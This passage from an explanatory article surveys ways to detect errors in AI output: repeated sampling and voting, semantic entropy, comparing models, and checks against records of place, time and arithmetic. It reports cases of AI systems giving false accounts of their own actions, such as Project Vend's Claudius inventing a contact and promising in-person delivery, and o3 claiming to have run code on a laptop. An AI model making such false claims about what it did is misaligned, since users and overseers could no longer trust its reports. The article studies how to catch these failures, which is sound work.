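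Andrews and Sarkar found closer agreement, with a correlation of 0.91 between their rankings of 15 models by consistency and by Brier score. But stock returns are a special case, because a forecaster can do little better than give each range its usual frequency. If returns were normally distributed, that strategy would score about 0.205, and the models' scores all fell between 0.197 and 0.216. In this task, contradictory probabilities may account for much of a model's avoidable error. On questions that require knowledge, a consistent model can still lack the relevant facts. Some models may also have seen the actual returns in training, which would have improved both their accuracy and consistency.

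Training a model to forecast more accurately can also make it more consistent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the outcomes of past events. On a set of questions about events up to 2028, the model's total violations on the trading measure fell by 15% and its conjunction violations fell by 75%, but its negation violations increased.

Making a model's forecasts more consistent does not seem to reliably make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster, a program that asks GPT-4o-mini related questions and adjusts its answer to the probability a trader would have chosen. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks used to adjust them, but not reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

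In the worked example, changing 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.55 and 0.45 improves the pair's average Brier score by only 0.0025, whether or not the event happens. But a single forecast can get worse. If the event happens, the first forecast was better at 0.6 than at 0.55. ArbitrageForecaster returns only the answer to the original question, so it can make that answer worse even when the pair improves.

The less informative of two confidence measures for the same model can score better on consistency. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) used two-step questions, such as asking for the mayor of the town where a certain author was born. A model should be at least as confident once it is told the town. Qwen-30B broke this rule on 4.9% of questions when it stated its confidence as a number, and on 31.0% when confidence was measured by how often its repeated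 answers agreed.

Yet on a separate set of factual questions, the stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.559, compared with 0.825 for agreement. The stated numbers rarely broke the rule because nearly all of them were close to 1. A different check exposed the problem by testing whether the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers summed to 1. The stated numbers missed this total by about 5 on average because the model was almost certain of several incompatible answers at once.

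## Asking a language model the same question again

A tester can also repeat the original question instead of asking related ones. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much, so one question can produce many different answers. If the question has a single correct answer, answers that differ in meaning cannot all be true.

Suppose a tester asks a model ten times what year a bridge opened. The model answers 1932 six times, 1931 three times and 1923 once. At most six of these answers can be right, so at least four are wrong. In general, if the largest group of matching answers contains *m* of the *N* answers, at least *N* − *m* are wrong.

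This constraint is hard only when a question has exactly one correct answer. A model asked ten times to "name a river in France" could give ten different correct answers. The bound also applies to the ten answers together, but a user normally receives just one, and even the group of six may be wrong. In practice, disagreement is therefore soft evidence about any one answer, much as the CORE score uses it for predicted molecules.

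### Majority voting

Majority voting uses the repeated answers to choose a better one instead of raising an alarm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced this method for questions that take several steps of reasoning:

1. Show the model a few worked examples, so that it writes out its reasoning.
2. Sample many solutions to the same question (40 in their main experiments).
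3. Ignore the reasoning and return the most common final answer.

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Google's PaLM-540B scored 56.5% with a single solution, produced by always picking the most likely next word, and 74.4% with voting. The much weaker UL2-20B improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%. Giving more weight to solutions with higher model probabilities did no better than a plain vote, because PaLM assigned similar probabilities to all its solutions, right or wrong.

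Voting helps only if the right answer is the most common one. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and one particular wrong answer the other 40%, a vote among 40 samples is right about 90% of the time. If the percentages are reversed, the vote is right only about 10% of the time, which is worse than a single sample. Voting depends on errors being spread across different wrong answers, as do methods that estimate accuracy from agreement and training that rewards a model for matching its own majority answer.

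### SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy

A program can count votes for a number more easily than for a paragraph. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) adapted the idea to longer texts. They had GPT-3 write a passage about a person or other subject, generated 20 more passages from the same prompt, and compared each sentence of the first passage with each of the 20.

In one version of SelfCheckGPT, a language model judges whether each of 20 new passages supports the sentence. "Yes" scores 0, "no" scores 1 and anything else scores 0.5. The sentence's score is the average, so five "yes" and 15 "no" answers give 0.75. Because the model is checking for support, a true detail that the new passages leave out also looks suspicious. Another version uses a smaller model trained to recognise contradictions. The other three compare wording, word frequencies or the answers to multiple-choice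 questions about the sentence.

Manakul and colleagues labelled 1,908 sentences from 238 passages by hand and found errors in 73% of the sentences, so flagging sentences at random would have had a precision of 73%. A method based on GPT-3's own word probabilities reached an average precision of 83%, and they report that SelfCheckGPT did considerably better than this type of method. Precision would be lower on a current model, which makes fewer errors.

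Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures how widely the answers are spread over different meanings. The program first samples several answers, then groups those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" form one group. If *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*, the entropy is

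*SE* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ.

For the ten answers about the bridge, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so

*SE* = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90.

The score would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if they were all different. An engineer sets the score above which the program raises an alarm. The formula uses only the sizes of the groups, so the score is 0.90 whether the bridge opened in 1932, in 1923 or in a year that none of the answers gave.

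All these methods multiply the computation needed for an answer. A vote among 40 samples takes 39 extra calls to the model. The SelfCheckGPT test passages averaged eight sentences, so the version that asks whether each sample supports each sentence needs 20 extra passages and about 160 further queries to check one passage. Semantic entropy with ten samples needs at least nine extra answers and up to 90 runs of a smaller model, which compares each pair of answers in both directions.

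An engineer can take fewer samples by stopping once a consensus has formed. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) simulated such a rule. It used about 20 samples per question instead of 50, and the majority answer was wrong no more often.

Asking again may work less well with fewer samples or weaker models. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested several detectors on 600 answers from four small models, with five samples per question. Agreement between samples had an AUROC of only 0.638, and semantic entropy tended to rate correct answers as more suspicious than incorrect ones. However, error rates differed by a factor of 37 between subject areas, so the pooled results may partly reflect differences between subjects.

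### Errors that a model repeats

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its answers don't contradict each other. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied these self-consistent errors in four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They had each model give its most likely answer to a science or trivia question, then drew 15 more answers at random. If the first answer was wrong and all the others had the same meaning, they counted it as a self-consistent error. They then tested how well different detectors distinguished each kind of error, self-consistent or varying, from correct answers.

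| Detector | AUROC, varying errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Same, plus a second model's internal activity | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

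The ranges cover the four models and two sets of questions. The researchers trained each classifier on one set and tested it on the other.

The poor result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition. If every self-consistent error has an entropy of zero, no correct answer can have a lower entropy. Since ties count half, the AUROC equals half the share of correct answers that also have zero entropy. For example, if 90% of correct answers are unanimous, the AUROC is 0.45. Some measured values are slightly above 0.5, which is possible because the detector used its own ten samples, and these did not always agree.

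The other detectors' decline is more informative because they don't compare repeated answers. Even the model's internal activity was less useful for telling correct answers from self-consistent errors than from errors that varied.

Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Varying errors became much rarer as the models got larger, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Asking again can therefore reveal a smaller share of a larger model's errors. If a small model makes 40 errors in 100 answers and ten are self-consistent, asking again can reveal at most 30 of the 40, or 75%. If a larger model makes 15 errors and ten are self-consistent, asking again can reveal at most five of the 15, or 33%.

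The exact numbers depend on how the researchers drew the samples. A wrong answer that a model gives 95% of the time has a 46% chance of appearing in all 15 samples, but only an 8% chance of appearing in all of 50. A higher temperature would also make some of these errors vary. But most detectors would still rate an answer that appears 95% of the time as reliable.

The problem also appears in newer models. Ding analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate computer science course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question. The table shows results on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions.

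| Model | Majority answer right, all questions | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Majority answer right, those questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with written reasoning | 58% | 59% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 52% |

GPT-4.1 gave the most consistent answers when asked the same question again, but its consistency was the weakest sign that an answer was right. High agreement among its answers raised the chance of a right answer only from 48% to 52%. A program that automatically accepted its high-agreement answers would have accepted nearly as many wrong ones as right ones.

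Ding then ran a small test on Anthropic's Claude models, using 48 questions and ten samples per question. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and its majority answer was wrong on 36% of those. The mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement questions. These rates are rough because there were so few questions, and some of the errors may be in the answer key. On one question, GPT-4.1 and all three Claude models in the test chose the same option, but the answer key listed a different one.

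### Why more samples don't solve the problem

Samples might agree on a wrong answer because the model tends to give that answer, or because something else makes the samples resemble each other. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tried to separate these explanations. They grouped samples into runs and used a model's other runs on a question to estimate how often it gave each answer. They then simulated runs by drawing each sample independently with those frequencies. Among runs with a wrong majority, they divided the level of agreement in the simulated runs by the level in the real ones. A ratio of 1 means the model's tendency to give certain answers fully accounts for the agreement.

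They tested five open-weight models from the recent Qwen3.5, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 series on GPQA and on AIME, a maths competition whose answers are whole numbers. The ratio was between 1.00 and 1.06 in all ten cases, and the small excess over 1 came from estimating the preferences from only a few runs. Asking these models the same question more times therefore gives a more precise measure of how often they choose each answer, but cannot show which answer is right. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, a thousand samples will show about 90% agreement, just as ten would.

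The AIME questions were mostly too hard for the models as tested, since only 1% to 22% of individual answers were right. On GPQA, 40% to 49% were right, and the ratios were even closer to 1.

For the GPT-4.1 models, Zhang and colleagues reused Ding's data and found lower ratios, from 0.81 to 0.93 on GPQA and from 0.59 to 0.78 on AIME. Samples within a run therefore agreed more than the other runs predicted. The prompts, rather than the models, may explain this. The people who collected Ding's data wrote their own prompts, and a particular prompt may have pushed a whole run towards one answer. When Zhang and colleagues let preferences vary from run to run, this variation more than accounted for the gap on AIME, but they could not separate the effect of the model from the effect of the data collection.

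If prompts matter this much, changing the prompt may reveal errors that repeating it does not. The same paper compared pairs of runs in which GPT-4.1 mini answered the same question under nominally the same settings. The majority answer differed between the two runs in 40% of cases on GPQA and 82% on AIME. Even among GPQA runs in which at least 98% of samples agreed, it differed in 17% of cases. Two different answers to one question cannot both be right, so each of these cases includes an error that would have been hidden by the near-unanimous agreement within a run.

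Changing the order of the options in a multiple-choice question has a similar effect. The correct answer does not depend on the order, so a change in the chosen answer is a violation. Ding tested 48 GPQA questions with two random reorderings. GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content in every order for only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's for 35%. Some of the agreement between samples therefore reflected the position of an option more than its content. Asking the question in several orders takes no more queries than repeating it in one order.

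### False claims that follow from earlier ones

In a long answer, an early mistake can also lead to later mistakes that are consistent with it. A model generates each sentence from the question and everything it has already written. If it has written that a scientist studied in Vienna when she studied in Prague, it may then invent a Viennese supervisor to match.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured how much more likely a claim is to be false when the previous claim was false, using web searches to check claims from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely. The larger model made fewer errors overall. After a true claim, its next claim was false 29% of the time, compared with 74% for the smallest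 model. After a false claim, the larger model's rate rose to about 50%.

Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a series. These follow-on claims were also nearly four times as common (10,900 compared with 2,858). A threshold set to catch first mistakes will therefore miss many of the mistakes that follow. This comparison covers only false claims, so it doesn't show how well semantic entropy separates either group from true claims.

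Generating the new samples from a different starting point may solve this problem. A sample that continues from the false statement about Vienna is likely to be consistent with it. SelfCheckGPT generates complete new passages from the original question, and some of these might place the scientist in Prague. However, this would not help if the model had learned that she studied in Vienna and repeated the claim every time.

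### Comparing answers from different models

A second model may not repeat the first one's mistake. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. They therefore added a second model's internal activity to their classifier, which raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors to between 0.79 and 0.88. The method needs labelled training examples, but only one pass through the second model for each answer.

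Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, seem to have found the opposite. They compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from HELM, a Stanford University leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random wrong answers would have matched 33% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random wrong answers.

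Both results can be true because the two studies measured different things. Suppose model A makes self-consistent errors on 100 questions, and a tester asks model B the same questions.

| Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|
| B is right | 60 |
| B is wrong, with a different answer from A | 16 |
| B gives A's wrong answer, but not every time | 14 |
| B gives A's wrong answer every time | 10 |

Tan and colleagues' measure divides the last row by all 100 questions, which gives 10%. Kim and colleagues' measure leaves out the questions that B got right. B matched A on 24 of the other 40, or 60%. The 9.6% also comes from questions without a list of options, where two models can be wrong in many more ways.

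A tester who compares one answer from each model needs a third figure, the share of A's errors on which B gives a different answer. In the example, the comparison would reveal 76 of A's 100 errors and miss the 24 on which B gave the same answer. Neither study reports this share directly. It depends on how often B is right and how often the two models make the same mistake.

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more errors, and that more accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. Wrong answer keys may explain some of this. If the listed answer to a question is wrong, two models that both answer it correctly will appear to share an error, and accurate models will do this more often. But wrong keys are unlikely to explain all of it. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions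 they both got wrong (about 22% of all the questions), although neither company had announced any connection between the two models.

Newer models share errors too. In Ding's small test, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, when about five would be expected by chance. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 did so on six of 12, when about three would be expected, which could plausibly be a coincidence.

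Choosing a second model from a different family helps less than one might expect. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Gorbett and colleagues applied this formula to verdicts read from the internal activity of their 15 models. With one method of reading the verdicts, the average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. If both models are wrong 20% of the time, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but reducing both error rates to 15% would lower the share to 6.8%. In the actual data, the share was 9.8% within families and 8.9% between them. With a second method, it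 was 8.4% within families and 8.9% between them, so using a model from a different family no longer helped. A tester should therefore usually give more weight to a second model's accuracy than to its family.

### Voting with several models

Several models can also vote together. In *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025) divided 40 samples equally among a team of models, then calculated the majority answer and the semantic entropy across all the samples. This can expose a self-consistent error. If one model gives the same answer in all 20 of its samples and another gives a different answer in all 20 of its samples, each has an entropy of zero. Their combined entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69, which reveals the disagreement, although the vote is tied.

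The researchers formed teams from 15 models with 6 to 141 billion parameters and tested them on 11 sets of questions. They compared each team with each of its members working alone with all 40 samples. Among 586 teams whose members were strong and about equally capable, 92% were more accurate than their best member, and 92% had a higher AUROC for detecting errors. On average, the teams improved on their best member by only 1.3% in accuracy and 1.8% in AUROC, and on their middle-ranked member by 3.7% and 5.6%. The comparison with the middle-ranked member is often more realistic, because a user may not know in advance which model will do best. The 586 teams came from only 15 models, so their results are not independent.

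Sampling from a mix of models usually costs less than taking all 40 samples from the strongest one, because the others tend to be cheaper. But adding much weaker models can make error detection worse, since their answers often differ from correct ones.

Teams of stronger models outperformed their best member more reliably. Till and colleagues suggest this is because stronger models repeat their errors more consistently, which leaves more for the other models to catch. They acknowledge that stronger models may also share more errors, as Kim and colleagues found, which would have the opposite effect. The first effect seems to have been larger in Till and colleagues' tests, but those tests did not include the strongest models of 2026.

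A vote among models can also be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the wrong answer often won the vote.

Yet all 15 models were wrong on only 1.6% of the questions, while the majority was wrong on 15.7%. So when the majority was wrong, at least one model was right about 90% of the time. Flagging every question on which any model disagreed would therefore have caught at least that share of the majority's errors. It would probably also have flagged many questions that the majority got right, but the study does not report how many. A lawyer would still have to look up the law to find out which model was right.

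## Testing written claims against place, time and arithmetic

A program can do some of this looking up itself when a claim comes down to a place, a time or a number. Checks on cars and molecules start from boxes and coordinates, but a language model writes sentences, so the program first has to turn them into data. This takes four steps:

1. Extract who, where, when and how much from each sentence, and keep the sentence itself.
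2. Link each name to a record, such as a person to a staff number, a town to its coordinates or a football club to its fixture list.
3. Apply a constraint to the linked data.
4. Report any conflict along with the sentences and records behind it, so that a person can judge it quickly.

### One person in two cities

Suppose an AI-drafted police report says that Sergeant Khan interviewed a witness in Leeds at 14:00 and joined a meeting in London at 14:40. The cities are about 270 km apart, so Khan would have had to average 405 km/h. Impossible-travel alerts use the same calculation, but with places and times taken from logins instead of prose.

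The check needs a speed limit and some allowance for vague places and times. Let *d* be the distance between the two places, *t* the time between the two claims and *v* the highest speed the check accepts. If *r* is the allowance for the size of the places and *ε* the allowance for inexact times, the check fires when

*d* − *r* > *v*(*t* + *ε*).

With *v* set at 300 km/h, roughly the speed of a fast helicopter, and no allowances, Khan could have travelled at most 200 km, so the check flags the claim. The table shows how the result depends on how the report is interpreted.

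| Reading of the report | Distance | Time | Speed needed | Check fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly as written | 270 km | 40 min | 405 km/h | yes |
| The two cities include their outskirts, 40 km in total | 230 km | 40 min | 345 km/h | yes |
| Each time could be 15 minutes out | 270 km | 70 min | 231 km/h | no |
| The Leeds clock was on British Summer Time and the London clock on UTC | 270 km | 100 min | 162 km/h | no |

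The limit of 300 km/h also assumes that Khan did not travel by jet. That is a safe assumption about a police sergeant, but it means the limit is not quite absolute. It is less certain that both sentences refer to the same person. The force may employ two sergeants called Khan, in which case both sentences could be true.

Extraction can fail even when the report is right. Khan may have "joined a meeting in London" by video from Leeds, and a program might misread "was due in London at 14:40" as a statement that Khan was there. A report can also correctly quote a false claim, such as a suspect's alibi. The frog in the Heber City report would not have been an error if the draft had said that it was in a film.

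These failures compound because each comparison uses several extracted facts. The Khan check needs a person, a place and a time from each of two sentences. If a program reads each of the six correctly 97% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all six right only 83% of the time. A mistake can create a false conflict or hide a real one. Showing the original sentences beside each alarm lets a person spot false conflicts, but this doesn't help with hidden conflicts because they raise no alarm.

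### A football match that did not take place

In October 2025, West Midlands Police gave a report to Birmingham's safety advisory group, which advises on public events. The report was about supporters of Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli football club that was due to play at Aston Villa. It said that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, in the group stage of the Europa Conference League.

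There was no such match. Cooke writes in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026) that someone at the force traced the statement to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The chief constable had twice denied to Members of Parliament that AI was the source. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) says that he later confirmed it was, and that the force had failed to do "even basic due diligence" on its information.

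Checking West Ham's fixture list would have caught the error. Gizmodo reported that the club played the Greek team Olympiacos that day, and a club's first team cannot play two matches at once. Checking a list of the clubs in the Conference League would also have caught it, because West Ham was in the Europa League that season.

The report also didn't mention any inquiry to London's Metropolitan Police about the supposed match. Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, said in evidence quoted by Commsrisk that he would have expected the force to make one. A program could look for such omissions, but they are much weaker evidence of an error than a conflicting fixture.

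Gizmodo reported that Microsoft could not reproduce the error. Asking Copilot the same question several times might therefore have produced conflicting answers, although the software could have changed before Microsoft tried.

Cooke lists seven other inaccuracies in the same report, none of which a fixture list would have exposed. The report said that Maccabi supporters had thrown members of the public into a river in Amsterdam in 2024. Dutch police said that one Maccabi supporter had been thrown into a canal, apparently by members of a pro-Palestinian group. Both versions are physically possible. The Home Affairs Committee found that some of the false claims about Amsterdam also came from Copilot, so the same tool produced an error that was easy to check and others that were not.

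One of the seven did conflict with the force's own paperwork. The report said that 5,000 Dutch officers had been deployed, but a letter from the force two weeks earlier had said 2,000. A program that compared the two documents could have flagged the difference. It could not have supplied the right number, because neither document matched the 1,200 that Dutch police gave Cooke's inspectors. The conflict is also uncertain, because the report counted officers "over a number of days" and the letter may have meant one day.

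The false match did not cause the original decision to exclude Maccabi's supporters. The group gave that advice on 16 October, eight days before it met to consider the written report.

### Claims to have a body or a laptop

Some AI systems make false claims about themselves. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an experiment in which the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. According to The Decoder, Claudius discussed a business deal with a nonexistent "Sarah" at Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project. It then claimed to have signed contracts in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in the cartoon *The Simpsons*. The next day it told customers it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

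A staff list from Andon Labs would have shown that Sarah was imaginary. The delivery promise has to be checked against the list of tools the model could use, because no log can contradict an event that has not happened yet. Willison's *Project Vend* mentions a notes tool, web search, messages to customers and control over prices. None of these could carry a drink across an office, so the promise was impossible to keep. But human staff could keep a promise that an order would arrive on Tuesday, and the tool list could not show whether that promise was true.

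In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce reported that outputs from a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 included the claim that the model had run code on its own laptop. A language model has no laptop. It can run code only by calling a connected tool. The surrounding software can log every call, so if the log contains no call, the model did not run the code.

Checking the log is more useful than a rule against claims of using a laptop, because it also catches false claims that are believable. Coding agents run tests every day, so "I ran the tests and they all passed" sounds plausible. The statement is false if the log has no matching call, and even if there is one, the program still has to compare the claimed result with the recorded output.

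### Averages that cannot exist

Arithmetic can expose an error without any outside record. Suppose an AI-written summary says that 28 people rated a service in whole numbers from 1 to 7, with an average of 5.19. The ratings must add up to a whole number, but 28 × 5.19 is 145.32. A total of 145 gives an average of 5.18 and a total of 146 gives 5.21, so no set of 28 such ratings has an average that rounds to 5.19.

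Nick Brown and James Heathers devised the GRIM test, short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means", to check published psychology papers. For *n* whole-number answers and a reported average *m*, the test takes the whole numbers on either side of *n* × *m*, divides each by *n* and rounds the result. If neither result matches *m*, the average is impossible.

The test weakens as the number of answers grows. With 28 answers, only 28 of the 100 two-decimal values between consecutive whole numbers are possible, so the test would catch 72% of wrong averages picked at random. With 80 answers it would catch 20%, and with 100 or more it would catch none. If each of 28 people answers four questions and the summary averages all 112 answers, every two-decimal value is possible. Real mistakes are also not random. For example, someone who copies the average from another group of 28 people will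 report a wrong number that passes.

Brown and Heathers examined 260 recent articles in leading journals and could apply the test to 71. Of these, 36 contained at least one impossible average and 16 contained several. They asked for the data behind 21 articles and received nine sets. Each of the nine confirmed at least one reporting error, and three of the articles needed extensive corrections.

Nine out of nine is good evidence that the alarms are reliable, but the sample is small enough that the true precision could be about 70%, and authors who share their data may differ from those who do not. An impossible average also does not show what went wrong. If one of the 28 people skipped the question, 27 answers adding up to 140 would give an average of 5.19. The average would then be right, but the reported number of answers would be wrong.

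### Asking a language model what is impossible

Every check so far requires someone to have thought of the constraint first. A language model that could recognise impossible events in general would not need separate rules for frogs, football matches and laptops.

Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, tested whether language models assign lower probabilities to impossible sentences than to merely unlikely ones. They used base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained to answer questions. Each test compared two sentences that differed in one word. For example, a car might get a parking ticket from an explorer, which is unlikely, or from a brake, which is impossible.

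The models did well when the possible event was typical and the impossible word had nothing to do with the subject. But when the impossible word was related to the subject and the possible word was not, as with "brake" and "explorer" in a sentence about a car, every model did no better than chance in both English and Mandarin, and on average the models preferred the impossible sentence. Size did not help, since no model in a family ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters ever rose above chance on the English version.

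This is a good reason not to use a sentence's probability as an impossibility check. It is weaker evidence about whether a model can judge impossibility when asked, which the study did not test. The sentences also covered only one kind of impossibility, objects doing things that only living things can do. A model may contain better information than its sentence probabilities reveal. In *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025), a classifier that used a model's internal activity matched people's judgements of what is possible better than one that used the model's probabilities.

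Later studies found that stronger models can recognise that something is impossible without acting on it. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 1,145 requests that each combined an impossible premise, such as fuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, with distracting numbers. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the problem and declined in 54.8% of cases, and eight of the 12 did so in fewer than 30%. These rates don't apply to everyday use, because the researchers selected requests that another model had failed.

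Some answers mentioned the problem and then carried out the request anyway. When the researchers asked four models only about the underlying fact in these cases, more than 90% of the answers were correct, so the models usually had the relevant knowledge.

The study's own percentages fail an arithmetic check. Each answer gets exactly one label, so the percentages for each model should total about 100%, but they exceed it for all 12 models. Claude Opus 4.7 declined correctly in 54.8% of answers, missed the problem in 31.1% and noticed it but complied in 13.5%, which makes 99.4%. Another reported figure implies that in a further 11.9% it noticed the problem only after starting on the numbers, which brings the total to 111%. The figures would be consistent if the 31.1% already included the 11.9%, and the 54.8% would then be unaffected.

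*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026) uses problems where an exact number separates possible from impossible. For example, a steel beam collapses above a certain load, and a spinning disk bursts above a certain speed. Yang and Wang calculated each limit with two independent programs, then wrote problems just below or above it. The models had to calculate several quantities and report the problem as "solved" or "cannot solve". The table shows six of the 12 models.

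| Model | Impossible beams rejected | Impossible disks rejected | Possible beams solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 20 of 20 | 18 of 18 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 20 of 20 | 18 of 18 | 20 of 20 |
| Fable 5.1 | 15 of 20 | 17 of 18 | 20 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 of 20 | 17 of 18 | 20 of 20 |
| Opus 5 | 1 of 20 | 9 of 18 | 20 of 20 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0 of 20 | 5 of 18 | 19 of 20 |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol also rejected every problem in a finer set, including some that exceeded the limit by only 0.01%. None of the six models rejected a possible design. The last three models could calculate the collapse load precisely when asked only for that, so poor arithmetic does not explain why they accepted beams loaded 10% to 30% beyond it.

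Some of the acceptances are defensible because the problems did not say which of two beam sections governs the strength at the middle support. In engineering theory, the weaker one does, but a model that used the stronger one would have found 14 of the 20 impossible beams possible. The other six are impossible with either section, yet Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each rejected only one of them.

Yang and Wang then wrote new designs that stated this assumption and asked only whether each load or speed could be reached. Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible designs, and Gemini rejected all 20 it received. Neither model rejected a possible design. When Opus 5 had to give a full answer about the same 40 impossible designs, it accepted 21.

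An engineer can therefore ask about feasibility in a separate query before trusting a full answer. Even with a perfect score on 40 designs, the true recall could be about 93%, and this test covered only two kinds of problem. A weaker model, GPT-6-Luna, rejected 14 of 20 impossible disks when asked the same kind of question.

The full answers often contained enough information for a simpler check. In 10 of the 21 designs that Opus 5 accepted, its reply described the load or speed as too high, and in five more it included a limit below the stated value. All 15 replies still reported "solved". A program that extracted the limit and the stated value and compared them could have caught these errors without any knowledge of beams. It would have caught none of Gemini's errors, because the replies in which Gemini accepted a design did not include the limit.

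A well-written document may be harder for a model to judge. In *PhysDox* (2026), models checked plans for measuring signals from the human body. Many of the plans combined real devices and sensible settings in ways that could not work. The study concludes that models tended to assume that a complete, professional-looking procedure was physically sound. Unlike a model, a program that compares a date in a report with a fixture list gives the same result however well the report is written.

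### Travel plans

AI-written travel plans are a convenient test because they consist almost entirely of places, times and prices. The TravelPlanner benchmark gives a language model a travel request and a fixed database of flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions. A program applies 13 checks to the resulting plan. Eight test common sense, such as whether the route is reasonable and whether the details come from the database. The other five, called "hard constraints", test what the traveller asked for, such as the budget, although a plan that breaks them may still be possible to carry out.

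*LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026) describes the benchmark's two scores. The micro pass rate is the share of individual checks that the plans pass, and the macro pass rate is the share of plans that pass every applicable check. The macro rate can be much lower. If a plan has a 95% chance of passing each of 13 checks, and the results are independent, it has only a 51% chance of passing all of them.

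*HiMAP-Travel* (2026) reports how many plans passed every check when requests had five or more simultaneous constraints. The share was 2.1% for ReAct, a common design in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools, and 36.8% for the HiMAP-Travel system, which divides the planning among several agents.

These figures do not show how many plans were physically impossible, because a plan also fails if it costs too much or sends the traveller to the same restaurant twice. They also do not show what share of unworkable plans the checks catch, because the benchmark defines a good plan as one that passes them. A plan could pass all 13 checks and still be unworkable for a reason that none of them covers. The scoring program also counts a check as passed when it does not apply to the plan.

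*Trip+* (2026) checks more details that could make a journey impossible, including the order of events, opening times, transfers between places and the arithmetic of costs. Each check is pass or fail. The checks fall into three groups, and the feasibility score is the mean of the three pass rates. A plan that fails only one of ten checks in one group, because it includes a transfer that does not exist, would score (1 + 1 + 0.9)/3, or about 0.97, even though the traveller would be stranded. The average is useful for comparing planning systems, but someone who wants to use a plan needs to see each violation.

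Outside a benchmark, no complete database exists to match names against. *ATLAS* (2025) tested travel plans that drew on live web searches, using a language model to judge whether each travel detail existed on the web. The judge and the planner used the same base model, so they may share errors. Querying a booking system would avoid this weakness, though the system could still list a restaurant that closed last week.

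## Running the checks and training models to pass them

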